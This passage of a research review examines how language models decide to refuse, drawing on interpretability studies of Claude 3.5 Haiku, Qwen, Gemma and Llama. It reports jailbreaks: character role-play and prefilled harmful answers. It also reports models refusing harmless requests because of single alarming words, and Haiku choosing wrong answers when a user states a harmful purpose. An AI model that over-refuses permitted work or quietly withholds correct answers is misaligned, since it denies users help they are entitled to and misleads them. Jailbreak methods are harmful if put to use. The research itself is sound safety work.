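| Michael Jordan | Inhibit known-answer features | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
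| Michael Jordan | Activate unfamiliar-name features | Does not refuse |
| Josh Batson | Activate known-answer features | Makes up an answer instead of declining |
| Andrej Karpathy | Inhibit known-answer features | Eventually declines |

The failure in the third row may mean only that the known-answer features are much stronger. In the example, adding 2 for an unfamiliar name would raise Jordan's input from −5 to −3, which would change nothing. But the successful interventions also needed strengths high compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

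Without any intervention, Haiku credited Karpathy with a famous paper that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. These features seem to respond to a familiar name even when Haiku doesn't know the answer to the question, which pushes the model towards answering whatever the user asks about that person.

### Not knowing and not helping

Refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals due to harm start from opposite defaults. Haiku declines a factual question unless known-answer features suppress the refusal, but it will write an advertisement unless harm features trigger one. Both kinds of refusal typically begin with "I apologize", and features that represent a conversation with an assistant contribute to both.

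A shared input and a shared opening do not show that the "can't answer" features and the harmful-request features affect each other. Lindsey and colleagues trace them in separate graphs and describe no experiment that changes one group and measures the effect on the other. One such experiment would activate the known-answer features on a request for bomb instructions. If Haiku still refused, this would suggest that confidence in an answer does not override the refusal of a harmful request.

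The best evidence of a link comes from other models, in which Joad and colleagues could cause refusals of harmful requests using a direction derived from tasks a model can't do. However, being unable to do a task is not quite the same as not knowing a fact.

### Polite features and the first word

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) examines refusals for lack of knowledge in three small open models. The 784 test questions are about science, history, culture and cinema, and are not harmful requests. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined the other 147, nearly always with an opening such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

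All 147 of Qwen's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. Kazei infers that Qwen, unlike Haiku, answers by default and that the date prompts it to decline. But the year alone cannot be the trigger, because Qwen gave wrong answers to 246 other questions about this period instead of declining. A probe on Qwen's activations was also about ten percentage points better than a text-only classifier at predicting which of these questions it would decline. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku, declining 97.5% of the recent questions that it did not answer correctly.

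Kazei looked for a refusal direction in Qwen by training a probe to separate refusals from wrong answers, using the final layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. Kazei then used an SAE to identify features that resemble the probe's direction or are more active on refusals. Most are stylistic, such as official language, polite phrasing, apologies and hedging. One, feature 2191, represents the word "As", the usual first word of a refusal.

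Kazei added the direction of feature 2191 to the activations for 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. In all 30 cases, Qwen's most likely first word became one that normally opens a refusal. The apology feature had been active on 97% of refusals, yet adding its direction never made Qwen begin with an apology. Kazei concludes that only feature 2191 has the causal effect. But Kazei ran the full test only on that feature, so the evidence about the others is mostly correlational.

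Steering changed the first word of the reply, but only about a third of the steered replies were refusals, and Qwen answered in the rest. Forcing the reply to start with the same words, without changing the activations, produced about the same proportion of refusals. The feature therefore seems to control how the reply opens, and Qwen then continues from that opening as it would with any other text.

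This matters for research on harmful requests because studies often measure refusal by the probability that a reply begins with "I", and a feature could raise that probability without making the model refuse. The problem is smaller where researchers also read whole answers, as they did after the ablations in Haiku. The style features are not very surprising, because the final layer's activations have to determine the next word. The SAE reproduced only about half of the variation in the activations. Kazei notes that it is untested whether refusals of harmful requests use the same direction in Qwen.

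### The start of the Assistant's turn

The Assistant role affects refusals of harmful requests partly through the tokens that mark whose turn it is. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that Haiku's harmful-request features, which respond to many kinds of danger, are often active on the new lines between the user's request and the word "Assistant". On the disguised bomb request that Haiku failed to recognise, two related features at these positions reached only about 2% of their activation on the ordinary bomb question. A reply was about to start in both cases, so these features seem to reflect whether Haiku has recognised a harmful request.

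Other models also refuse less often without the tokens after the request. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* connects this with a hypothesis from Leong and colleagues that whether a model refuses depends too heavily on template tokens.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) examines an attack in which someone writes the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model continue it. After 500 tokens of such text, Gemma 2 9B refused to continue for only 0.4% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. When the researchers inserted the same tokens that normally open the model's turn into the middle of the answer, the refusal rate rose to 90.8%.

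The harmful text was the same with and without the inserted tokens, so alarming words alone did not determine whether Gemma refused. But the dependence on position doesn't look like good judgement either, because a harmful request is as much a reason to stop in the middle of an answer as at the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that mostly teaches models to refuse at the beginning of a reply.

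They also tried the method on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain sensitive words. Inserting the tokens at intervals while Gemma answered led to refusals on 6.2% of these prompts. This suggests that the model's response to the tokens is not just a reaction to words in the prompt. But the test is easier than judging the prompt alone, because the model can also draw on the harmless answer it has begun to write.

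Zhang and colleagues tracked seven transcoder features associated with refusal in layers 18 to 24 of a Gemma 2 chat model. The features were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer, but their activation rose sharply on the inserted tokens, especially on the name of the model's role and the new line after it. The model's reply also switched to a refusal.

This part of the study is weak evidence about what causes the refusal. It shows one harmful prompt, with no harmless one for comparison, and the transcoders came from the pretrained version of Gemma 2. The researchers did not suppress the features to see whether the refusal went away, so the features may help cause the refusal, or they may only prepare its wording after it is already determined.

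### Features that chat training adds

Pretrained models do not have an Assistant role until developers train them to play one, so one way to study its effect on refusal is to compare a model before and after that training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, did this for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that describes two models with one dictionary. Each feature has a single strength *f* for a given text, but a separate direction in each model:

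$$x_{\text{base}} \approx b_{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad x_{\text{chat}} \approx b_{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

A feature counts as chat-only if its direction has almost no length in the pretrained (base) model but a substantial length in the chat model. The team found that the usual way of training crosscoders falsely identifies many features as chat-only, because it can shrink a feature's direction in the pretrained model to zero even when that model uses the concept. A different training method largely avoided this.

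Several of the chat-only features in layer 13 concern refusal, and they respond to different things. One is active on requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to content based on stereotypes. Its activation is 47.9 on "I really don't like french people!" and zero on "How to build a bomb?", so it does not measure danger in general. There are also chat-only features for false statements by the user and for the limits of the model's knowledge. The features for ignorance and harm could still lead to the same refusal mechanism later in the model.

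About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens. To test whether these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues ran the later layers of the chat model on its own activations at template tokens and the pretrained model's activations everywhere else. This brought the predictions about as close to those of the full chat model as adding the more chat-specific half of some 3,000 top-ranked features at every token. For the first few words of a reply, adding that half closed about 50% of the gap between using the pretrained model's activations and using the chat model's own.

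The result concerns chat behaviour in general rather than refusals specifically. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an older one that has become active in new situations. The result therefore does not show whether fine-tuning creates refusal features or mostly reconnects what the model learned in pretraining.

### Moving a model towards the Assistant

Many jailbreaks tell a model to play a character who would comply. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates such characters from the default Assistant, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions in its normal role and as a range of characters, from a list of 275. They averaged the activations over the replies and took the difference:

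$$v = \mu_{\text{Assistant}} - \mu_{\text{characters}}.$$

They then tested the models with 1,100 combinations of a character and a harmful question. Without a character, the models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions. With one, the rate was between 65.3% and 88.5%.

Adding the direction *v* to the activations greatly reduced the harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Usually the model still answered the question, but harmlessly. In one example, Llama was playing a violent environmental extremist who was asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. Before steering, it suggested vandalism and cyberattacks. After steering, it suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators.

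The direction therefore affects more than refusal, and a researcher who counted only refusals would miss most of its effect. The jailbreaks also show that sensitivity to context can make a model less safe. The harmful question stayed the same, but adding the character led the models to answer it.

### A stated harmful purpose

A user's stated purpose is a better reason than a fictional character for treating the same question differently. In the preliminary note *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel and colleagues gave Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 correct answers).

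If Haiku had deliberately chosen the wrong answer every time, its accuracy would have been zero. An accuracy close to 50% could mean that it withheld the right answer on about half of the questions, or that it was nearly guessing. A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases, so Haiku apparently still represented which answer was right.

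Haiku normally picks an answer with attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and draws more information from positions with higher scores. If we describe both vectors as sums of features, the score is roughly

$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j q_i\, k_j\, w_{ij},$$

where *q* and *k* are the strengths of the query and key features and *w* says how a pair of them affects attention. A feature for needing to answer a multiple-choice question, on the query side, combines with the "correct answer" feature on the key side to raise the score of the right option. The heads then bring that option's letter forward.

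With the harmful statement present, these heads often attended more to the wrong option. This rules out the explanation that the heads select the right answer and a later part of the model reverses it. Goel and colleagues traced the change to a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side. In ordinary conversations, this feature is active when the assistant detects harm and offers an alternative. It lowers attention to text on which harm-detection features are active, but hardly interacts with the "correct answer" feature.

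The invented scores below show how this can change the answer.

| Situation | Right option | Wrong option | Haiku picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful statement | 4 | 1 | Right |
| Harmful statement | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Wrong |
| Harmful statement, "refuse and redirect" suppressed | 4 | 1 | Right |
| Harmful statement, harm detection raised on the wrong option | 4 − 5 = −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | Right |

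The last two rows correspond to real experiments. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention. Strengthening harm detection on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%.

By the same reasoning, weakening harm detection on the right option should also help, but it did not do so consistently. Goel and colleagues suggest that several harm features, spread over many layers, may feed into the "refuse and redirect" feature, so that suppressing one is not enough.

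The effect comes from fine-tuning in some way, because the pretrained model still answered every question correctly after a harmful statement. Something similar may happen when a user lists medical symptoms and asks for a diagnosis. Haiku typically recommends seeing a doctor, and a feature for the symptoms also interacts negatively with "refuse and redirect". Symptoms are not a harmful subject, so the mechanism may involve more than detecting danger.

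Haiku's behavior here is closer to contextual weighing than that of a model with a fixed weight for each concept would be. Its answers changed while the questions stayed the same, so they depended on more than the wording of the questions. In the heads, the effect of harm detection on attention is also multiplied by the strength of another feature, so the interaction is not a sum of separate cues.

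But the statements of purpose also add new words to the prompt, and the harm-detection features respond to harmful phrases. An alarming phrase might activate the "refuse and redirect" feature regardless of how it relates to the question. This could happen without Haiku working out what the user wanted to do. Haiku may pick the wrong letter because it attends less to the option that seems harmful, which does not require a plan to mislead the user.

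A better test of whether Haiku uses the stated purpose would pair each question with two statements that contain nearly the same alarming words. One user might want to poison a neighbour's dog, and another to stop a neighbour from poisoning a dog. If Haiku withheld the answer only from the first user, it would be using the purpose, whereas if it were matching keywords, its accuracy would be about the same in both cases. Goel and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

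## Single words that raise refusal in eight models

In the experiments on stated purposes, the alarming words and the harmful purpose appeared together, so either could have caused Haiku's wrong answers. Over-refusal tests separate the two by putting alarming words into harmless requests.

### Testing for over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 hand-written safe questions, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with a second, harmless meaning, such as "coke" for the soft drink. Others use an alarming word figuratively, apply it to a harmless target such as weeds, or place it in a video game. The test also includes 200 unsafe counterparts, made by changing the safe questions as little as possible. For example, a question about killing a Python process became one about killing a person. Without the counterparts, a model could get a perfect score by complying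 with every request.

Meta's Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with an explicit safe context, such as a game, though most of these refusals mentioned the context. For example, it declined to explain how to kill someone in a shooting game, saying it could not give such advice "whether in a video game or in real life". Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that models are too sensitive to certain words. But removing the system prompt reduced full refusals to 14%, so general instructions to be careful also contributed.

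Newer models soon answered nearly all of these questions, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. One language model wrote harmful requests and turned each into five harmless ones that still sounded risky. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a subset called Hard-1K that several leading models refused. Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. One would expect this if models differed more in caution than in their ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

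Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote as harmless are harmful, which would be roughly 1,400 of the 80,000. Harmful prompts are probably more common in Hard-1K, which contains the prompts that models refuse most, so refusing a Hard-1K prompt is not always a mistake.

Fixed tests also go out of date as developers train new models on them. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025), Pu, Cheng and colleagues instead generate new prompts for each model. They train a small classifier to predict which prompts the model will refuse, find the words that most affect the classifier, and have another model write harmless prompts around those words. Among 25 models, those from the same family tended to share trigger words, and words related to theft or insults ranked high in several families. However, the rankings measure each word's effect on the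 classifier, which may depend on individual words more than the model it imitates does.

### Adding a word

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of individual words on eight models: Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B, Phi-4-mini and five sizes of Qwen3.5. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and counted a reply as a refusal if the assistant said it could not or would not do what the user asked, even if it then helped.

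One experiment added a single word for something harmful to each of 130 prompts, without connecting it to the request. Every model had answered each original prompt in at least 20% of earlier attempts. Refusals rose in all eight models when the word came at the end.

| Model | Refusal rate before (%) | Rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 37 |
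| Qwen3.5-9B | 17 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 22 | 49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 29 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 4 | 18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 11 |

A word in the middle of the prompt had less effect, raising refusals by between 0 and 21 points.

The 130 prompts come from a collection of harmful requests, so these figures do not measure over-refusal. Part of the rise could also come from adding any stray word, because the comparison is with the original prompt.

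Another experiment avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues took 20 ordinary prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time and added either a neutral word or one of ten harm words, mostly sexual terms and slurs. With a harm word, the model refused 25.5% to 57.5% of the time, depending on the word. With a neutral word, it refused at most 2% of the time, except for one word that reached 9%. The researchers had picked the ten harm words from more than 70,000 candidates for their strong effect on the model's activations, so a typical alarming word would raise refusal much less.

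### Replacing a word

A stray word at the end of a prompt is unnatural, so Zhang and colleagues also changed words already in a request. They started with Hard-1K prompts that a model refused and that a separate classifier judged harmless. In each prompt, they replaced the word that contributed most to the model's internal signal for refusal with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusals fell by 3 points (Llama) to 28 points (Qwen3.5-4B). Replacing a word that contributed almost nothing changed refusals by at most 2 points.

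The synonyms did not always preserve the meaning. Two language models that had not helped to write the replacements judged whether the new prompt still made the same request. One accepted 61% of the replacements and the other 79%, compared with 86% and 97% for the words that contributed almost nothing. A different response may be reasonable if the request has changed, so the replacements that both judges accepted give a fairer estimate of the effect of wording alone. For those, refusals fell by 2 to 16 points, although no human checked the judgments.

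Changing one word did not stop most refusals. This is only weak evidence that the model was responding to the request as a whole, because many Hard-1K prompts contain other words that could also sound alarming.

### A direction shared by many words

To find out what an added word does inside a model, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair contained a harm word and a neutral word of the same length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For every prompt *p* and pair *w*, they added each of the two words in turn and compared the residual streams in a late layer, at the last two tokens before the reply:

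$$D_{pw} = h_{pw}^{\text{harm}} - h_{pw}^{\text{neutral}}.$$

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the effect of adding a word at all. The researchers then split the difference into four parts:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}.$$

The first part, μ, is the average over all prompts and words. *A* describes how the reaction to harm words in general differs in one prompt, and *B* describes how one word differs from the others. *I* is the remainder specific to a particular combination of prompt and word.

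As an invented example, suppose *D* is a single number that measures the push towards refusal.

| Request | "Bomb" added | "Fraud" added | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to open a locked door | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| How to bake a cake | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The overall average μ is 3. The push is 1 above average for the question about the door and 1 above for "bomb", so adding both to μ predicts 5 when "bomb" follows that question. The actual value is 6, so *I* is 1 for that combination.

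In Qwen3.5-4B, at the first of the two tokens, μ accounted for 30% of the total squared length of the differences, the prompt for 32%, the word for 15% and the combination for 23%. For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift pointed in a similar direction to μ, with a cosine of at least 0.82. The other three words, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", had the least effect on refusal.

Zhang and colleagues calculated a shared direction, μ, for each model and tested it by steering. Adding 1.5 times μ to prompts without an added word raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, while random directions of the same length raised them by at most 2. Subtracting 1.5 times μ after adding a harm word undid 41% to 92% of the rise the word had caused. The direction therefore accounts for much of a word's effect on refusal. It may overlap heavily with the refusal direction, since both are present just before the model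 replies and both can cause refusal.

The crossed design also keeps a word the same while the request around it changes. *A* and *I* together make up 55% of the total. They would be close to zero if a model only matched keywords, because "bomb" would then cause the same shift in every prompt. However, the 55% includes changes in the activations that are unrelated to refusal.

A further result addresses that objection. The researchers measured how far each word moved the activations along the shared direction, then subtracted the averages for the word and the prompt. The results had a correlation of 0.65 with the change in refusals, adjusted the same way. So when a word moved the activations unusually far in one prompt, it also tended to raise refusals unusually much there. The word's effect therefore depends on something in the prompt, though not necessarily the user's purpose.

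### From the word to the reply

Zhang and colleagues traced the effect in more detail in Qwen3.5-4B. At the position of the added word, 70% to 88% of the difference between the harm word and the neutral one was specific to the word, and it hardly predicted whether the model would refuse. Just before the reply, the part shared across harm words was larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 of 32 onwards. MLPs contributed 73% of the shift along the shared direction, nearly all of it from layer 18 onwards.

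In Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graphs, features for particular dangers likewise activate general harmful-request features. But Zhang and colleagues did not identify features, so it is unclear whether Qwen's shared direction represents a harmful request, a tendency to refuse, or both.

At the token that ends the user's turn, Qwen3.5-4B gave about as much attention to a harm word as to a neutral one, and direct attention to the word contributed only 1% of the shift. Shi and colleagues' 2024 explanation of over-refusal, that models attend too much to harmful words, therefore does not seem to hold here.

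The 1% figure may understate how much the model uses the word. Only eight of Qwen's layers use ordinary attention. The other 24 carry information forward in a running memory, and these memory components wrote 24% of the shift. Attention can also bring information to the end of the prompt that points along the shared direction only after an MLP transforms it. The information available to attention at the word's position was enough to distinguish harm words from neutral ones with 92–98% accuracy.

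Because the transformation happens late, the rest of the request could change a word's effect. But a keyword detector could also work this way, recognising the word early and making refusal more likely later.

### Is this keyword matching?

The model's replies suggest that it interprets the added word together with the request, rather than only reacting to a forbidden word. In the experiment with ordinary prompts, 98.6% of the refusals treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. For example, if a user asks for a story about a lighthouse and the prompt ends with the word "pornographic", a model that misunderstands the user in this way would refuse to write a pornographic story.

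A model can misunderstand a prompt even when it is able to spot the mistake. In a separate chat, the researchers asked Qwen3.5-4B to name the word that someone had accidentally inserted at the end of a prompt, and it confidently found the word in 267 of 321 harmful prompts. When the model responded to those 267 prompts, the added word still raised refusals by 33 points. However, the researchers had told the model in the separate chat that there was a mistake to find, and an ordinary prompt doesn't include that information.

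Zhang and colleagues also ranked 71,583 words by how far each one moved Qwen3.5-4B along the shared direction, once with 48 harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse and once with 40 ordinary prompts that it answered. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.32, though they should be nearly identical if each word had a fixed weight. "Bomb" fell from the 97th percentile on the refused prompts to the 70th on the ordinary ones, and "shoot" fell from the 91st to the 25th.

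Some of this difference may come from the measurement. The ordinary prompts were much longer, and the ranking based on them predicted refusals less well. On new prompts, its correlation with the effects of 40 test words was 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the other ranking. It also placed words such as "phytoplankton" high, although they did not affect refusals. The shared direction may therefore partly measure something else on ordinary text, such as how out of place a word is.

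The rankings differed between models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight. A list of forbidden words taken from one model would be only a rough guide to another.

Finally, the researchers compared safe and unsafe XSTest prompts in which "kill" was the word that contributed most to the refusal signal. Activations along the shared direction separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.998. The other words in the prompts differ, so a sum of separate cues could produce this result. But the result shows that the presence of "kill" doesn't determine where a prompt falls along that direction.

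The experiments are evidence against a fixed list of words that raise refusal. They also show that wording can change a model's response even when the request stays the same, as with the replacements that both judges accepted. Haiku showed a similar weakness when it refused the harmless question about detecting a bomb only because someone had spelled out the word.

### Harmless wording from harmful examples

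Wording that isn't alarming can also cause over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to associate refusal with harmless parts of their training examples. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video, both of which are harmless. If safety training pairs this request with a refusal, the example doesn't show which part of the request was the problem.

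Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts of a request refusal triggers. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request while keeping everything else, then checked that GPT-4o would answer the result. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally to retrieve them. They also made three sets of rewritten triggers, each less similar to the original wording than the last. In the most distant set, the request no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and was only about safely obtaining documents from an office.

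They trained three models: Llama 2 7B, and versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B that someone had altered to make them refuse less. Training minimised

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{refuse}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{answer}},$$

where the first loss is low if the model refuses the harmful examples and the second is low if it answers harmless ones. At α = 1, the models learned only from refusals, and Llama 3 refused 96–100% of the harmless requests, whether they were close to the training examples or not. A model trained this way may simply have learned to refuse everything, so the results for α = 0.2 are more informative. The table shows the percentage refused. The researchers detected refusals by looking for stock phrases.

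| Model | Harmless requests | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Original triggers | 3.6 | 71.4 |
| | Most distant rewrites | 2.0 | 45.4 |
| Llama 2 | Original triggers | 22.2 | 66.9 |
| | Most distant rewrites | 3.2 | 31.7 |

Refusals of the original triggers rose by 68 points in Llama 3 and 45 points in Llama 2, compared with 43 and 29 points for the distant rewrites. The increase was larger for requests more similar to the harmful examples, but the models also became much more likely to refuse requests that shared little wording with those examples.

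Xue and colleagues also examined the activations of Llama 2 after training with α = 1. They measured the cosine similarity between the vector at the last token of each prompt and the vectors for the triggers, averaging over layer 15 and later layers. Among harmless queries from the Koala conversation set, those that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than those it answered. The researchers conclude that being close to a trigger makes the model more likely to refuse a harmless query.

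The similarity could be a result of refusal instead of its cause. After this training, Llama 2 refused about 95% of the triggers. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harm from refusal, they found that activations at the end of the prompt tend to group by whether the model is about to refuse, so a refused query would resemble the triggers whatever its wording. Measuring the similarity before training and checking whether it predicts later refusals would avoid this problem.

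The best evidence for the explanation comes from changing the harmless examples. With about 22,000 ordinary instructions, Llama 3 refused 57% of the Koala queries and 96% of a set of school maths problems. When Xue and colleagues used 248 answered triggers instead, it refused 21% of the Koala queries and 1% of the maths problems, but still refused at least 92% of the requests in each of three harmful sets. Models seem to learn the distinction better from harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones in everything except the harm.

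But leftover phrases are unlikely to explain why the model refused nearly all the school maths problems, which share little wording with requests to steal documents. Training may have created a general tendency to refuse, which the answered triggers then reduced.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, deliberately linked refusal to individual words. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests with answers that explained the harm but did not open with a refusal sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". They then made five other versions of the data, each with a refusal sentence added only to the answers for requests that contained a particular word. They tested every trained model on 50 harmless questions for each word. The table shows the percentage of these questions that the models answered.

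| Word in the question | No refusal sentences | Sentences linked to this word | Sentences linked to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| Kill | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| Money | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| Steal | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| Shoot | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |

For every word, the model answered the fewest questions when training linked that word to refusal. The effect was small in some cases. A difference of 6 points is only three questions, and for "money" most of the drop occurred whichever word Kim and Kim chose. Still, the pattern across all five words is good evidence that a model can learn something close to keyword matching from about 50 examples.

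A fixed opening may matter more than the apology. When every training answer to a harmful request began with a refusal sentence, the model answered 39% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 71% when none did. Starting those answers with "Thank you for asking!" had nearly as much effect, reducing the figure to 44%. Perhaps using the same opening in every safety example leads the model to predict it from superficial cues and then continue as it did in training.

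These experiments show how fine-tuning could make a model sensitive to words, but not that the sensitivity arose this way in the eight models that Zhang and colleagues studied. Those researchers say they did not test whether safety training created the shared direction.

### Harm, wording and the border

Comparing the effects of harm and wording requires four kinds of prompt: harmful and harmless ones, each with and without alarming words. XSTest has alarming words in both its harmful and harmless prompts, so it varies the harm but not the wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that refusal follows harm more than alarming wording, and that wording mainly causes over-refusal.

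A model could show this pattern even if it gave an alarming word the same weight in every request. Suppose the model adds up the evidence for refusing into a score *s* and refuses with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

If an alarming word always adds 2 to the score, its effect on the refusal rate still depends on where the score starts.

| Request | Score without the word | Refusal rate without the word | Refusal rate with the word | Rise (points) |
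|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmless | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| Borderline | −1 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 |
| Plainly harmful | 4 | 98.2% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

The word makes a large difference only when the request is borderline. A researcher's conclusion about how much wording matters would therefore depend on whether the test used plainly harmful or borderline requests. Lee, Breck and Arditi chose borderline prompts for their gradient study for a similar reason.

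Many of the prompts in the word experiments were also fairly close to the border between answering and refusing. All eight models sometimes answered each of the 130 prompts in the insertion test, and the tests of the rankings used prompts that a model refused about half the time. The rises of up to 49 points therefore do not measure how often an alarming word changes the response to an everyday request.

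However, the border cannot fully explain the words' effects. In the simple model above, a word that adds 3 to the score always has more effect than a word that adds 2, so the ranking of the words by effect is the same in every request. In Qwen3.5-4B, this ranking changed considerably between the refused prompts and the ordinary ones, although the evidence is less clear because the prompts also differed in length.

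A fairer comparison would start with harmless requests that a model refuses about half the time. Researchers could make two versions of each, one that uses a more alarming word without changing the meaning and one that adds a harmful purpose without adding alarming words. If adding the harmful purpose usually moved the activations further towards refusal than changing the word did, that would be evidence that purpose affects the model's refusals more than wording does.
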